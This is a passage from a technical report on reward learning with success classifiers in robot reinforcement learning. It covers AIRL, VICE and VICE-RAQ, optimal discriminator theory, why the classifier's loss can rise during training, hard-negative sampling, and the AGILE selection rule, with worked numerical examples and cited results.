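AIRL (adversarial inverse reinforcement learning) uses the same comparison but also tries to recover a reward that remains useful after training. In *Learning Robust Rewards with Adversarial Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Fu, Luo and Levine (2017) objected that GAIL's discriminator ends up giving 0.5 to everything when imitation succeeds, which makes it useless as a reward for a new policy. VICE uses AIRL's discriminator but replaces the demonstrations with examples of success, so the user only has to show what a finished task looks like, not how to do it.

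| Method | Positives | Negatives | Quantity that training raises |
|---|---|---|---|
| GAN | Real images | Generated images | log D |
| GAIL | States and actions from demonstrations | The policy's states and actions | −log(1 − D) |
| AIRL | States and actions from demonstrations | The policy's states and actions | Logit of D |
| VICE | Successful states, with actions | The policy's states and actions | Logit of D |

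### What the best possible classifier computes

Let p₊(s) be the probability density of state s among the positives and p₋(s) its density among the negatives. With equally many of each, minimising the average cross-entropy means maximising

∫ [p₊(s) log D(s) + p₋(s) log(1 − D(s))] ds.

A classifier with unlimited flexibility can choose D separately for every state. Setting the derivative with respect to D(s) to zero gives p₊/D − p₋/(1 − D) = 0, and therefore

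D(s) = p₊(s) / (p₊(s) + p₋(s)).

Therefore D/(1 − D) = p₊/p₋, and the logit is log p₊(s) − log p₋(s), the log of the density ratio. This ratio measures how much more probable a state is among the positives than among the negatives. If the classes differ in size, every state's logit shifts by the same constant.

A numerical example shows what this does to the reward. Suppose the images fall into three kinds, and in 10% of the user's success examples the rim hides the base of the cube, so that the image could also show a failure. The table gives the best possible D early in training and later, with the logit in brackets:

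| Image | Positives | Negatives, early | D, early | Negatives, later | D, later |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cube clearly in the tray | 90% | 1% | 0.99 (4.50) | 40% | 0.69 (0.81) |
| Rim hides the base | 10% | 4% | 0.71 (0.92) | 30% | 0.25 (−1.10) |
| Cube clearly outside | 0% | 95% | 0 (−∞) | 30% | 0 (−∞) |

The ambiguous image loses its positive reward once the policy produces it often. This is intended, because a policy that exploits the hidden base would produce many such images. But the logit for the clear success also drops, from 4.50 to 0.81, although neither the image nor the task has changed. If the policy's images had the same mix as the positives, 90% clear and 10% ambiguous, both logits would be 0.

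The reward therefore depends on the negatives as well as the task, and when the negatives come from the policy, it changes whenever the policy changes. The reward for success can fall even when nothing has gone wrong. A changing reward complicates reinforcement learning, though, because many algorithms learn to predict future reward, and those predictions go out of date with every classifier update. Rewards saved from earlier episodes also go out of date, so the later system by Singh and colleagues stores states and actions without rewards and scores them with the current classifier each time it uses them.

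The formula that converts the density ratio into a reward also matters. Chirra, Teoh and colleagues (2025), in *On Discovering Algorithms for Adversarial Imitation Learning*, kept the usual discriminator and had a language model propose new formulas. In the simplified video game they used for the search, most log density ratios during training lay between −1 and 0, with a tail reaching about −2. The best formula they found gives rewards between 0 and 1, and almost no reward when the log ratio is below −1.8, where GAIL's formula still rewards nearly random behaviour. In that game, its normalised score was 12.5% higher than GAIL's. But across three such games, it beat GAIL under only three of five ways of regularising the discriminator, so the formula and the classifier's training have to be tuned together.

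### What the AIRL form adds

A policy can report the probability π(a|s) that it chooses action a in state s. AIRL puts this known number into the discriminator:

D(s, a) = exp(f(s, a)) / (exp(f(s, a)) + π(a|s)).

The network learns only f, and the logit simplifies to f(s, a) − log π(a|s). The second term gives extra reward for improbable actions, which keeps the policy's behaviour varied. *Non-Adversarial Imitation Learning and its Connections to Adversarial Methods* (2020) points out that AIRL departs from the GAN scheme by letting the −log π term change as the policy learns. A strict adversarial update would compute the whole reward from the previous policy.

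If training succeeds, D is 0.5 everywhere, so exp(f) must equal the expert's action probability. Suppose that in some state the expert moves the gripper left 80% of the time and right 20%. An ordinary discriminator's logit is then 0 for both actions, but f is −0.22 for left and −1.61 for right, so f still reflects the expert's preference. Under AIRL's assumptions about the expert, f is also the advantage, meaning how much better an action is than what the expert can expect on average in that state.

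An advantage depends on what actions do in the environment, so it may reward the wrong actions when the environment changes. Fu, Luo and Levine therefore split f into the sum of a reward g(s) and a correction γh(s′) − h(s), where s′ is the next state and h is a second learned function. Adding a correction of this form to a reward does not change which policy is best. They proved that g equals the true reward up to an added constant if the true reward depends only on the state and the environment is deterministic.

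They tested this by learning a reward from a simulated four-legged robot, then using it to train a new policy on a copy with two legs disabled. The new policy scored 130.3, compared with 315.5 for a policy trained on the true reward and −58.8 for a GAIL policy transferred directly. The learned reward was still useful on the altered robot, but much less effective than the true reward.

In VICE, f is meant to converge to the logarithm of the probability that the task is done, up to a constant. This is the log-probability reward described earlier. However, the derivation is only approximate. Solving the AIRL form for its best f gives

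f(s, a) = log [p₊(s, a) / p₋(s)],

where p₋(s) is how often the policy visits the state. The form removes the effect of the policy's choice of actions but not the effect of where the policy goes. If the policy visited all states equally often, p₋(s) would be a constant and f would depend on the task alone. A real policy visits some states far more than others, so f still falls for states that become common. In an appendix, Fu and colleagues acknowledge that their justification ignores changes in the policy's state distribution and that the negatives are therefore biased.

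### VICE in simulation

Fu and colleagues compared three rewards on simulated tasks. The first came from a classifier trained in advance to separate success examples from the states of a random policy. The second came from VICE. The third was the true success signal, 1 inside a goal region and 0 elsewhere. In the maze, a point had to reach a goal using only an overhead image. The "ant", a four-legged robot, had to crawl to a spot 3 m away, and in the pusher task an arm had to push a cylinder to a target. The table gives the average final distance to the goal over five runs, for the version of VICE that rewards success at every step:

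| Task | Success examples | Classifier trained in advance | VICE | True success signal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maze | 1,000 | 0.35 | 0.20 | 0.11 |
| Ant | 500 | 2.71 | 0.64 | 1.61 |
| Pusher | 10,000 | 0.25 | 0.09 | 0.17 |

With the classifier trained in advance, the ant hardly got closer to its goal. VICE did much better on the ant and pusher tasks, but in the maze the results varied too much between runs to show which method was better. The version of VICE in which the goal is to succeed at least once gave similar results.

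VICE also did better than training on the true success signal on two tasks, probably because the classifier's output can rise before the policy first reaches the goal region. The size of the advantage is uncertain because there were five runs and results with the true signal varied widely on the ant task. On the pusher task, VICE did about as well as a hand-written reward based on distances.

The fixed classifier in this comparison took its negatives from a random policy, which rarely gets near the goal, so it had few hard negatives to learn from. The experiment shows that the policy's own states make better negatives than random ones, but not that VICE would beat a frozen classifier trained on carefully collected near-misses, like those used in HIL-SERL. The SERL results do not settle this either, because Luo and colleagues did not use VICE in their experiments.

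VICE also needed many training steps. The ant and pusher runs each used 1,000 rounds of 10,000 steps, or ten million steps per run. At ten steps per second, a real robot would have to move continuously for more than eleven days to complete one run.

### Asking a person about the highest-scoring states

Singh and colleagues made the approach practical for real robots in 2019. They wanted to use fewer success examples and far less robot time. Their first method, reinforcement learning with active queries (RAQ), starts with an ordinary classifier. At fixed intervals, the program picks the state that the classifier has scored highest since the last query and asks a person whether the task is done. It then adds the image and the answer to the training data and trains the classifier on them.

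A more familiar strategy is to ask about the states where the classifier is least certain. The researchers found that this worked less well, because the classifier mainly needs to avoid false positives rather than be accurate everywhere. False positives have high scores by definition, and the policy learns to exploit them.

RAQ leaves nearly all of the robot's experience unused, since a person labels only about 0.1% of it. VICE-RAQ therefore combines the queries with VICE's automatic negatives and makes two further changes:

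- **Negatives from the replay buffer.** The original VICE uses only states from the current policy and then discards them. VICE-RAQ draws its negatives from a store of all past experience, the replay buffer, so the policy can learn from each step many times. It does not reweight old states to match the current policy.
- **No actions from the user.** The AIRL form needs an action for each success example, but a photograph does not contain one. VICE-RAQ draws an action from the current policy instead.

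VICE-RAQ adds a state to the positives if the person confirms it as a success. Otherwise nothing changes, because the state is already a negative. Any advantage of VICE-RAQ over VICE must therefore come from the extra positives, which show successes the policy itself achieved. The published algorithm does not remove a confirmed success from the replay buffer, so the same image can serve as both a positive and a negative.

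The robot experiments used a seven-jointed Sawyer arm that received only small camera images. The user gave 80 success examples for each task. The robot had to push a mug onto a coaster, drape a cloth over a box without wrinkles, or put a book into any empty slot on a shelf. Success rates come from 10 trials for each method and task:

| Task | Queries | Robot time | VICE-RAQ | RAQ | VICE | Classifier trained in advance |
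|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pushing | 25 | 90 minutes | 100% | 60% | 0% | 0% |
| Draping | 50 | 4 hours | 100% | 100% | 100% | 0% |
| Bookshelf | 75 | 3 hours | 100% | 0% | 60% | 0% |

VICE-RAQ was the only method to succeed on all three tasks, and the classifier trained in advance failed on all of them. The ranking of the two middle methods, RAQ and VICE, is less certain, because ten trials measure how reliable a trained policy is, but not how much results vary between training runs. In simulation, where each method was trained five times from just 10 success examples, both varied widely. On a door-opening task, each succeeded in some runs and failed in others, while VICE-RAQ reached nearly 100% success in all five. Many runs also used mixup to smooth the classifier's output, so the queries and negatives may not fully explain the gap to earlier work.

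The bookshelf task shows an advantage of classifiers over a single target image. The success examples included books in different slots, and the trained robot usually chose the nearest empty one. A reward based on similarity to one image would have trained the robot to put the book in the same slot every time.

### The intended equilibrium

In theory, training ends when the policy's states have the same distribution as the positives. The density ratio is then 1 and D is 0.5 for every state, so the classifier does no better than chance. Every state earns the same reward, so the reward gives no signal for changing the policy. Goodfellow and colleagues proved that a GAN reaches this point if both networks have enough capacity, the discriminator reaches its optimum at every step and the generator's distribution improves in small steps. The proof does not cover real training, because it assumes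 that updates are made directly to the distribution rather than to network weights.

A GAIL policy can match an expert's whole demonstration, which includes the approach as well as the goal. A VICE policy cannot fully match its positives, because they show only finished tasks and a robot that starts with the cube on the table must pass through unfinished states. If a share q of the negatives look exactly like the positives, the best D for those images is 1/(1 + q). If a policy puts the cube in the tray after 80 of 100 steps and leaves it there, q is 0.2 and D for a success is 0.83. If the episode instead ends at the first success after 80 steps, q is about 0.01 and D is 0.99. The theory behind VICE avoids this mismatch by comparing the positives only with the states in which the policy achieves the event, but the algorithm uses every state as a negative. A replay buffer moves training further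 from the theoretical equilibrium because early failures remain among the negatives after the policy has improved.

### Why training may miss it

The derivation of the best classifier assumes known densities, but a real classifier is trained on a finite set of images. *Improving Generalization and Stability of Generative Adversarial Networks* (2019) calls a network trained this way an "empirical discriminator". A large network can memorise 80 success images and give a low score to everything else, including new successes. Singh and colleagues note that VICE may need several thousand examples to prevent such overfitting, which may be why it failed at pushing with 80. Ho and Ermon describe a related problem in imitation learning, where exactly matching a finite set of demonstrations would rule out every state and action that the expert did not show.

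A discriminator output near 0.5 is also weak evidence of success. *Generalization and Equilibrium in Generative Adversarial Nets (GANs)* (2017) shows that training can appear successful while the generated distribution remains far from the real one. A robot's classifier may be too weak to distinguish a seated part from one that sits slightly too high, so the true success rate must be measured separately.

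Alternating updates can also cycle without converging. *Which Training Methods for GANs do actually Converge?* (2018) demonstrates this with a GAN that has only two parameters, θ and ψ. All the real data are at 0, the generator always outputs θ, and the discriminator's logit for an input x is ψx. At equilibrium, both parameters are 0. If θ starts above 0, the discriminator learns a negative slope, which rewards lower outputs. The generator lowers θ, but the slope is still negative when θ reaches 0, so θ continues below it. The discriminator's slope then becomes positive, and θ rises again. With infinitely small updates, θ² + ψ² never changes, so the parameters circle the equilibrium without getting closer. In experiments with ordinary alternating updates, they also settled into stable cycles.

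*The GAN is dead; long live the GAN!* (2025) proves that a newer GAN loss has the same problem, and that regularising the discriminator's gradient makes training converge if it starts near the equilibrium and the learning rate is small enough. These toy models have no robot, noise or deep network. They show that cycling can occur even in the simplest case, but not how often it occurs in robot training.

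How often the classifier is updated relative to the policy also matters. Goodfellow and colleagues warned that a generator trained for too long against an unchanged discriminator may produce nearly the same output every time, and a frozen success classifier is the extreme case of an unchanged discriminator. But training the discriminator to completion in every round leads to overfitting when data are limited. For their simulated tasks, Singh and colleagues tried 5, 10 and 100 classifier updates after every 1,000 robot steps. Ten worked well in almost every case, though five was slightly better for VICE-RAQ on the door task.

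## Why the classifier's loss rises during training

The loss of a jointly trained success classifier can keep rising even when training is going well, unlike in most machine learning, where this means that something has gone wrong. The classifier's negatives come from a policy that is learning to produce images like the positives, so as the policy improves, even a perfect classifier is less able to tell the two classes apart. Le, Nguyen and Phung (2017), in *KGAN*, describe training a GAN's generator as maximising the loss of the best possible discriminator, which makes a rising loss the purpose of the training.

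But the loss also rises when the classifier gets worse. To tell the two cases apart, we need to know the lowest loss any classifier could reach on the current images, and how far the actual classifier's loss is above it.

### The lowest attainable loss

The best possible classifier gives every state the probability D = p₊/(p₊ + p₋). Adding its average cross-entropy on the positives to its average on the negatives gives the lowest attainable loss:

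L_min = −∫ p₊ log[p₊/(p₊ + p₋)] ds − ∫ p₋ log[p₋/(p₊ + p₋)] ds.

Let p_mix = (p₊ + p₋)/2 be an equal mixture of the two classes. Writing 2p_mix for p₊ + p₋ takes a log 2 out of each integral and leaves two Kullback-Leibler divergences:

L_min = 2 log 2 − KL(p₊ ‖ p_mix) − KL(p₋ ‖ p_mix) = log 4 − 2 · JSD(p₊, p₋).

JSD, the Jensen-Shannon divergence, is the average difference between each class's distribution and the equal mixture of both. As *The Little Book of Generative AI Foundations* (2026) explains, it ranges from 0 to log 2. It is 0 when the classes have the same distribution and log 2 when they do not overlap. It also equals the mutual information between an image and its label, which is the average amount of information a single image provides about its class.

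The lowest loss the classifier can reach is therefore 0 when the policy's images look nothing like the positives, and log 4 (about 1.386) when the two distributions match. Goodfellow and colleagues derived this formula for images. *Imitation Learning from Imperfect Demonstration* (Wu, Charoenphakdee and colleagues, 2019) notes that it also holds for GAIL, where the distributions are over states and actions.

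Papers and programs report this loss on two scales. *Adversarial Soft Advantage Fitting* (Barde, Pineau and colleagues, 2020) adds the averages for the two classes, as this report does, so a classifier that always answers 0.5 has a loss of 1.386. Le and colleagues give each class a weight of one half, which makes the same classifier's loss 0.693. The losses below are sums unless stated otherwise.

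In the tray example from the previous section, the lowest loss any classifier could reach on the early mixture of images was 0.14. That minimum rose to 1.03 on the later mixture, in which 40% of the policy's images clearly showed the cube in the tray, so more classifier training could not bring the loss on those images back to 0.14.

### Successes with the label "failure"

In that example, nearly four fifths of the later loss comes from images that clearly show the cube in the tray. Such images appear among both the positives and the negatives, because VICE labels every image from the policy as a failure. To isolate this effect in a simpler case, suppose that every positive shows a success, a share q of the policy's images show successes of exactly the same kind, and the rest of its images are obvious failures.

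The best score for a success is again 1/(1 + q), and a failure gets 0. Each positive then costs log(1 + q). Each success among the negatives costs log((1 + q)/q), and the obvious failures cost nothing, so

L_min = log(1 + q) + q · log((1 + q)/q).

The table also gives the classifier's accuracy when it accepts every image with a score above 0.5, measured first against the training labels and then against what the images show.

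| Real successes among the negatives (q) | Lowest loss | Score of a success | Accuracy by the labels | True accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0 | 1.00 | 100% | 100% |
| 10% | 0.34 | 0.91 | 95% | 100% |
| 50% | 0.95 | 0.67 | 75% | 100% |
| 90% | 1.31 | 0.53 | 55% | 100% |
| 100% | 1.39 | 0.50 | 50% | no failures left |

As long as the policy still fails sometimes, this classifier separates successes from failures perfectly. Its loss rises only because the labels are wrong. The loss and training accuracy alone would make it look almost useless.

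The falling score can still harm training, depending on how the program turns it into a reward. If the reward is the logit and successes make up a fraction q of the negatives, a success receives log(1/q). This shrinks from 2.30 at q = 10% to 0.11 at q = 90% but stays above the reward for a failure. If the program instead gives a reward only when D exceeds 0.85, successes stop receiving any once they make up 18% of the negatives.

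The loss rises fastest at the beginning. Its slope with respect to q is log((1 + q)/q), which is large when q is small, so about a quarter of the total increase occurs by the time q reaches 0.1. A healthy classifier's loss should therefore rise sharply soon after the policy's first successes.

q is a share of images rather than attempts. In the earlier example of a policy that succeeds after 80 steps, the lowest loss is 0.54 if the cube stays in the tray for the last 20 steps of the episode, but only 0.07 if the episode ends at the first successful image. Two teams with equally good policies could see very different losses because their episodes end differently.

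### The same effect in a contrastive loss

Mislabelled successes also raise the lowest attainable InfoNCE loss. If m of the negatives are indistinguishable from the match, even the best model can only give the match and those m negatives the same score and rule out the other negatives. The match then gets a probability of 1/(1 + m), so the lowest attainable loss is log(1 + m).

*Understanding Negative Samples in Instance Discriminative Self-supervised Representation Learning* (Nozawa and Sato, 2021) includes this term in a lower bound on the loss for contrastive learning on images, where negatives often belong to the same class as the match by chance. The proof uses the fact that removing any negative lowers the loss. Removing all the negatives from other classes leaves only the match and the m negatives from its own class. If these all have the same score, the loss is log(1 + m).

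When each of the K − 1 negatives is a success with probability q, the number m varies from one batch to the next and follows a binomial distribution. *Do More Negative Samples Necessarily Hurt in Contrastive Learning?* (2022) uses the same distribution for accidental matches in ordinary contrastive learning. With K = 64, averaging log(1 + m) over this distribution gives:

| Real successes among the negatives (q) | Expected number (m) | Lowest InfoNCE loss | Share of the loss from guessing |
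|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0 | 0 | 0% |
| 1% | 0.6 | 0.4 | 9% |
| 10% | 6.3 | 1.9 | 46% |
| 50% | 31.5 | 3.5 | 84% |
| 100% | 63 | 4.16 | 100% |

InfoNCE is more sensitive to mislabelled successes than binary cross-entropy. At q = 10%, the lowest possible loss is 24% of the loss from guessing for binary cross-entropy and 46% for InfoNCE. A single lookalike halves the probability of the match, and a batch of 63 negatives will usually contain several. A larger K makes this worse. In Nozawa and Sato's example with ten equally common image classes, 32 negatives include at least one from the match's own class about 97% of the time.

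A model can learn well even when its minimum loss is high. Nozawa and Sato point out that one standard method gave its best results on those ten classes with about 500 negatives, which almost certainly include lookalikes. *Do More Negative Samples Necessarily Hurt in Contrastive Learning?* also proves that, when the classes are equally common, the features that minimise the loss do not become less useful for classification as the number of negatives grows. Both results are about negatives drawn at random from a fixed dataset, and neither covers a policy that produces more and more successes as it learns.

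The rising minimum also lowers the mutual information estimate that researchers calculate as log K minus the average loss. *Simpler, Faster, Stronger* (2021) notes that this estimate can never exceed log K, which is 4.16 here. At q = 10%, the best possible model's estimate drops by nearly half, to about 2.2, although the model still recognises every success. The derivation of the estimate in *Representation Learning with Contrastive Predictive Coding* also assumes that the negatives come from the overall distribution of the data, but a policy's own states do not.

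### Hard-negative sampling with an unchanged policy

The loss can rise even if the policy never changes and every label is correct, because a program can choose to train on harder negatives. Robinson, Chuang and colleagues (2020), in *Contrastive Learning with Hard Negative Samples*, proposed a rule for this. Applied to a success classifier, it selects a negative state s with probability proportional to

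p₋(s) · exp(h · f(s, c)),

where f is the model's current score and h ≥ 0 sets the hardness (the paper calls it β). With h = 0, the program draws negatives at their natural frequencies. As h grows, it concentrates on the negatives that currently score highest. Robinson and colleagues prove that the loss then approaches the worst value that any choice of true negatives could produce.

Suppose that successes score 2, that 90% of the failures are easy and score 0, and that the other 10% show a cube on the rim and score 1.8. With K = 64, replacing the sum over the negatives with its expected value gives these losses for the same model:

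| Hardness (h) | Rim images among the negatives | InfoNCE loss |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10% | 2.63 |
| 1 | 40% | 3.29 |
| 2 | 80% | 3.79 |
| very large | 100% | 3.96 |

The model ranks every success above every failure in all four rows, but at the highest hardness its loss is close to the 4.16 it would get by guessing.

This selection rule has the same form as the exponential tilt described earlier for a fine-tuned policy, π₀(τ) · exp(r(τ)/β). If the classifier's score is the reward, training the policy makes high-scoring attempts more common in much the same way, with 1/β in the role of h. The policy is therefore also a hard-negative sampler for the classifier. The main difference is that Robinson and colleagues try to exclude negatives that really belong to the positive class, while training the policy also makes real successes more common, and VICE then labels them as failures.

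In their image experiments, harder negatives made the training task harder but often led to better features. With 510 negatives per image, a simple classifier trained on those features was 7.3 percentage points more accurate on one dataset and 3 points more accurate on another, but the gain disappeared on a third. On the first dataset, hard sampling needed 60 passes through the data to match the standard method's result after 400.

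Making h very large did not help further. Robinson and colleagues suggest this is because the hardest negatives often belong to the same class as the match, and their method only partly corrects for this. When they used true class labels to form the positive pairs, which improves the correction, accuracy rose with h until it levelled off. So hard negatives seem to be useful mainly when their labels are right.

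### Why losses on different negatives are not comparable

*Hard Negative Mixing for Contrastive Learning* (Kalantidis, Sariyildiz and colleagues, 2020) trains a model with extra hard negatives, made by blending the features of existing negatives with each other or with those of the image to be matched. With these artificial negatives included in the ranking, the model ranked the true match above all negatives much less often than a model trained without them. The two models performed about equally well when the artificial negatives were left out. The new model's features were slightly better for classification, scoring 79.0% against 78.0% on a set of 100 image classes.

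*SynCo* (2024) points to a similar pattern in an existing method, whose later version does worse at the training task than the earlier one but produces better features. This evidence is weaker because Kalantidis and colleagues list two other changes that could explain the improvement. All these experiments judge the features on a separate task. A robot uses the success classifier's scores directly, so better features help it only if the scores improve too.

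Binary cross-entropy has the same problem. Suppose the classifier scores successes 0.9, images of a cube at the far end of the table 0.05, and images of a cube on the rim 0.8. If 10% of the negatives are rim images, the summed loss is 0.31. The policy then improves until 60% of the negatives are rim images, and the classifier learns to score rim images 0.6 instead of 0.8. The loss more than doubles, to 0.68, although the classifier has become better at the rim images and no worse at the others.

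A loss curve from joint training therefore cannot show by itself whether the classifier is improving. Comparing losses between two training runs is no more reliable, because each policy produces its own negatives.

### The classifier's own share of the loss

A real classifier never quite reaches the minimum. For each state, let D* be the best possible score and D the actual one. The loss is then

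L = log 4 − 2 · JSD(p₊, p₋) + excess,

and the excess is

∫ (p₊ + p₋) · [D* log(D*/D) + (1 − D*) log((1 − D*)/(1 − D))] ds.

The expression in square brackets is the KL divergence between the two yes-or-no predictions. It is 0 when they agree and grows quickly when the classifier is confidently wrong.

A policy can therefore raise the loss in two ways. It can produce images that are more like the positives, which raises the minimum, or it can find images that the classifier misjudges, which raises the excess. For a robot, the first is learning the task and the second is reward exploitation. *Deep Latent-Variable Models for Text Generation* (2022) makes a similar point about GANs. Unless the discriminator is optimal, a generator that does better against it may only be exploiting its errors, without getting closer to the real data.

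The minimum loss is never higher than log 4, so a loss above log 4 must include some excess. The classifier may still judge the task well. If a classifier gives 0.99 to every success and 0.01 to every failure, and stays fixed while the policy improves, its loss is 2.32 once half the negatives are real successes, compared with a minimum of 0.95. That is higher than the loss of a classifier that always answers 0.5, yet the fixed classifier is still right about every image. Training it further would lower its loss by making it less confident about true successes.

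### Measurements that separate the causes

Six causes can raise the loss, and several may be at work at once. Four measurements help to tell them apart:

- **Loss on a fixed labelled set.** A person labels a few hundred images once, including near-misses and some of the policy's own successes. The classifier never trains on them.
- **Loss by type of negative.** The team records the loss separately for easy failures, near-misses and images that really show a success.
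- **Accuracy on fresh and old policy states.** The team saves a labelled sample from each stage of training and tests the current classifier on all of them.
- **True success rate.** A person or a separate sensor judges a sample of attempts. With 50 attempts and a success rate near 50%, the margin of error is about 14 percentage points.

The table shows what to expect when each cause acts alone. Its entries follow from the formulas and examples above, not from an experiment that isolated each cause.

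| Cause of the rising loss | Fixed labelled set | The policy's own states | True success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harder but correct negatives | Loss steady or falling | Near-misses become more common; a person confirms that they are failures | Often rising |
| Mislabelled successes | Loss rises on successes, but they still outrank failures | Much of the loss comes from images that a person judges successful | Rising |
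| Classifier lags behind the policy | Little change, unless the set contains the new failures | Accuracy is worse on fresh states than on old ones | Flat or falling, even if the reward rises |
| Forgetting of old negatives | Loss rises on failures that the policy has stopped producing | Accuracy is worse on old states than on fresh ones | May drop when old failures return |
| Changed class balance | All logits shift by about the same amount | The change disappears after a correction for the class ratio | No direct effect |
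| Miscalibration | Loss rises, but ranking and accuracy do not change | Rescaling the logits removes most of the rise | No direct effect at first |

Harder negatives and mislabelled successes are easy to confuse, because both put high-scoring images among the negatives. The most direct way to tell them apart is to have a person look at the negatives with the highest loss. If most of them show the cube on the rim, the classifier has more to learn. If most show it in the tray, further training on these labels will lower the score of real successes. RAQ already queries a person about the highest-scoring states, so a team that uses these queries gets this information without extra ones.

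**A lagging classifier** has trained too little on what the policy does now. *Learning Reasoning Rewards from Expert Demonstrations with Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2025), a paper on training language models, warns that a single discriminator update for each policy update makes the discriminator lag behind the policy, so the reward becomes noisy and easier to exploit. *Non-Adversarial Imitation Learning and its Connections to Adversarial Methods* also notes that the reward fits only the current policy, so a large policy update can quickly make it invalid.

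To test for a lag, the team can freeze the policy, collect a new batch of its states, and train a copy of the classifier on part of that batch until its loss on the rest stops improving. If the loss falls a long way, the original classifier was lagging behind the policy. If it hardly falls, either the lowest possible loss for any classifier has risen or this type of classifier cannot do any better. The test needs held-out states because a large network could lower its training loss by memorising the states it trained on.

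The retrained copy may still miss differences that matter. For example, *Inverse RL Helps Align AI by Imitating Humans* (2026) uses a discriminator for language models that receives only eight numbers about each answer, including its length, its topics, and scores for helpfulness and harmlessness. If a policy's answers matched the human answers on all eight numbers, the discriminator's loss would be at chance level however much the answers differed in other ways.

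**Forgetting** can stay hidden for a while. *Persistent Negatives for Adversarial Black-Box On-Policy Distillation* (2026) describes how a discriminator can forget when it trains only on a language model's latest answers. A kind of failure that is absent from the latest batch no longer contributes to training, even if the model could produce it again. The loss on current data stays low until the old failure returns, then jumps. Testing on saved states can reveal the problem earlier. A later section covers the usual remedy, training on a mixture of new and old negatives.

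**Class balance** matters when the program averages the loss over all images instead of over each class separately. Unequal classes shift every logit by a constant, the logarithm of the ratio of positives to negatives. With 200 positives and 1,000 negatives, the shift is −1.61, and an image equally typical of both classes gets a score of 0.17 instead of 0.5. A classifier that has learned only the class ratio has an average loss of 0.45 with these classes and 0.69 with equal classes. The average loss can therefore rise as a team adds positives to even out the classes, without any change in the images themselves. To check for this, the team can subtract the log class ratio from every logit and give both classes equal weight when averaging the loss.

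**Miscalibration** means the classifier's scores do not match the true frequencies of success. Suppose 90 of 100 similar images are successes. The classifier's average loss is 0.33 if it scores them all 0.9 and 0.47 if it scores them all 0.99, although its accuracy is 90% either way. The standard check is to group images with similar scores and count the successes in each group. Multiplying all logits by a single number, chosen on a labelled set, corrects simple overconfidence without changing the ranking.

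Some programs discourage extreme scores during training, which changes the scale of the loss. *TAD* (2026), a method that trains robot policies to imitate a teacher policy, labels the teacher's states 0.9 and the student's 0.1 instead of 1 and 0. With these labels, even a discriminator that separates the two groups perfectly has a loss of at least 0.65. With ordinary labels, the same loss would mean considerable overlap between the groups.

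### When a falling loss is bad news

A loss near zero means that the classifier can almost always tell the success examples from the policy's states. This is normal early in training. If the loss stays near zero after the policy has begun to succeed, the classifier is probably relying on some difference other than task success. For example, if the user photographed the success examples in the morning and the robot trains in the evening, the classifier may learn to recognise morning light and reject the robot's successes along with its failures.

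*Non-parametric estimation of Jensen-Shannon Divergence in Generative Adversarial Network training* (2017) shows mathematically that, under certain conditions, the optimal discriminator outputs 1 for all real data and 0 for all generated data. Its loss is then 0, but every generated example gets the same score, so the scores cannot show which examples are closer to being right. In reinforcement learning, every state the policy visits would get the same reward. The log-probability reward can amplify small differences between low scores, as Goodfellow and colleagues found when they switched their generator's objective to log D, but it cannot create differences the classifier has not learned.

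A classifier that has memorised its success images also has a very low training loss. Testing a classifier on a few success images held back from training will reveal both this problem and the lighting problem, as long as some of those images come from the robot's own attempts under its usual conditions.

The loss also falls when the policy gets worse. If the share of real successes among the negatives drops from 50% to 10%, the lowest attainable loss drops from 0.95 to 0.34. The robot has partly unlearned the task, as the true success rate shows, but the loss curve looks as if the classifier has suddenly improved.

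Finally, a low average loss can hide a rare but serious error. If 1% of the negatives show a cube on the rim and the classifier scores them 0.99, they add only 0.05 to the loss. The loss can keep falling as the classifier improves on the easy images, while the policy can still exploit this false positive. Once the policy does, those images become common and the loss rises, but by then the policy has trained on the wrong reward. Recording the highest score among confirmed failures, alongside the average loss, can catch the error earlier.

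## When the policy's successes are labelled as failures

In the previous section's example, the best possible classifier gave real successes lower scores as they became more common among the negatives, but it still ranked them above failures. This ranking holds only if the policy's successes look exactly like the user's examples. If they look different, the classifier can learn to reject them, and the policy loses its reward for completing the task.

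### How success lowers its own reward

Suppose the user's success examples show the red cube in all parts of the tray, and 10% of them show it in the near left corner. That corner is the easiest for the policy to reach, and after some training 40% of the policy's images show the cube there. An optimal classifier would give such an image a score of p₊/(p₊ + p₋) = 0.1/(0.1 + 0.4) = 0.2. If the program gives a reward only for scores above 0.5, the policy now gets no reward for the only way of succeeding it has learned. A cube elsewhere in the tray would still score close to 1, but the policy may not be able to put it there.

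Training then moves the policy away from a behaviour that worked. As successes become rarer among the new negatives, the classifier may score them higher again, so the success rate can rise and fall repeatedly or just decline.

The classifier may also start to rely on irrelevant features, like the morning light in the earlier example. This becomes more likely as the policy improves, because the cube's position becomes less useful for telling the user's examples from the policy's images. *Task-Relevant Adversarial Imitation Learning* (Żołna, Reed and colleagues, 2019) demonstrated this problem with simulated robot arms and 100 human demonstrations per task. A policy trained with GAIL could lift a block, but failed when the scene also contained two blocks irrelevant to the task.

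Their method, TRAIL, makes two changes. The first, early stopping, ends an episode once the classifier's score has stayed above the episode's median for ten consecutive steps, so that few successful images enter the negatives. The second penalises the classifier for distinguishing the first frames of the demonstrations from the first frames of the policy's episodes. Neither group shows any progress on the task, so only irrelevant features can separate them. TRAIL reached expert-level performance on all four main tasks. Early stopping alone did worse on every task and failed completely at inserting a block, so keeping most successes out of the negatives was not enough to prevent the classifier from using irrelevant features.

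### Discarding the highest-scoring states

Bahdanau, Hill and colleagues (2018), in *Learning to Understand Goal Specifications by Modelling Reward*, trained a policy and a success classifier together on many instructions at once. Their method, AGILE, runs in a 5 × 5 grid world where the policy moves around, picks up coloured blocks and drops them. The main task has 990 instructions, such as putting a red circle directly above a blue square. The classifier receives a picture of the grid and the instruction, and its loss is

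L = E_B[−log(1 − D(s, c))] + E_G[−log D(s, c)],

where G is a fixed set of instructions paired with finished states, and B is a buffer of 100,000 states that the policy has visited, each paired with the instruction it was following. The reward is 1 if D is above 0.5 and 0 otherwise.

To keep real successes out of the negatives, the researchers added a selection rule:

1. The program draws states from the buffer and scores them with the current classifier.
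2. It discards the highest-scoring ones as possible successes and keeps only a share ρ, those with the lowest scores.
3. It trains the classifier on the remaining states as negatives, together with an equal number of positives.

The best setting was ρ = 25%, which discards three quarters of the policy's states, so getting 128 negatives for a training batch requires scoring 512 states. (The paper's pseudocode divides by 1 − ρ where it should apparently divide by ρ. As written, it would leave only about 43 negatives.) The best value may be this low because episodes last 30 steps, so a policy that reaches the goal after eight steps and stays there spends nearly three quarters of the episode in successful states.

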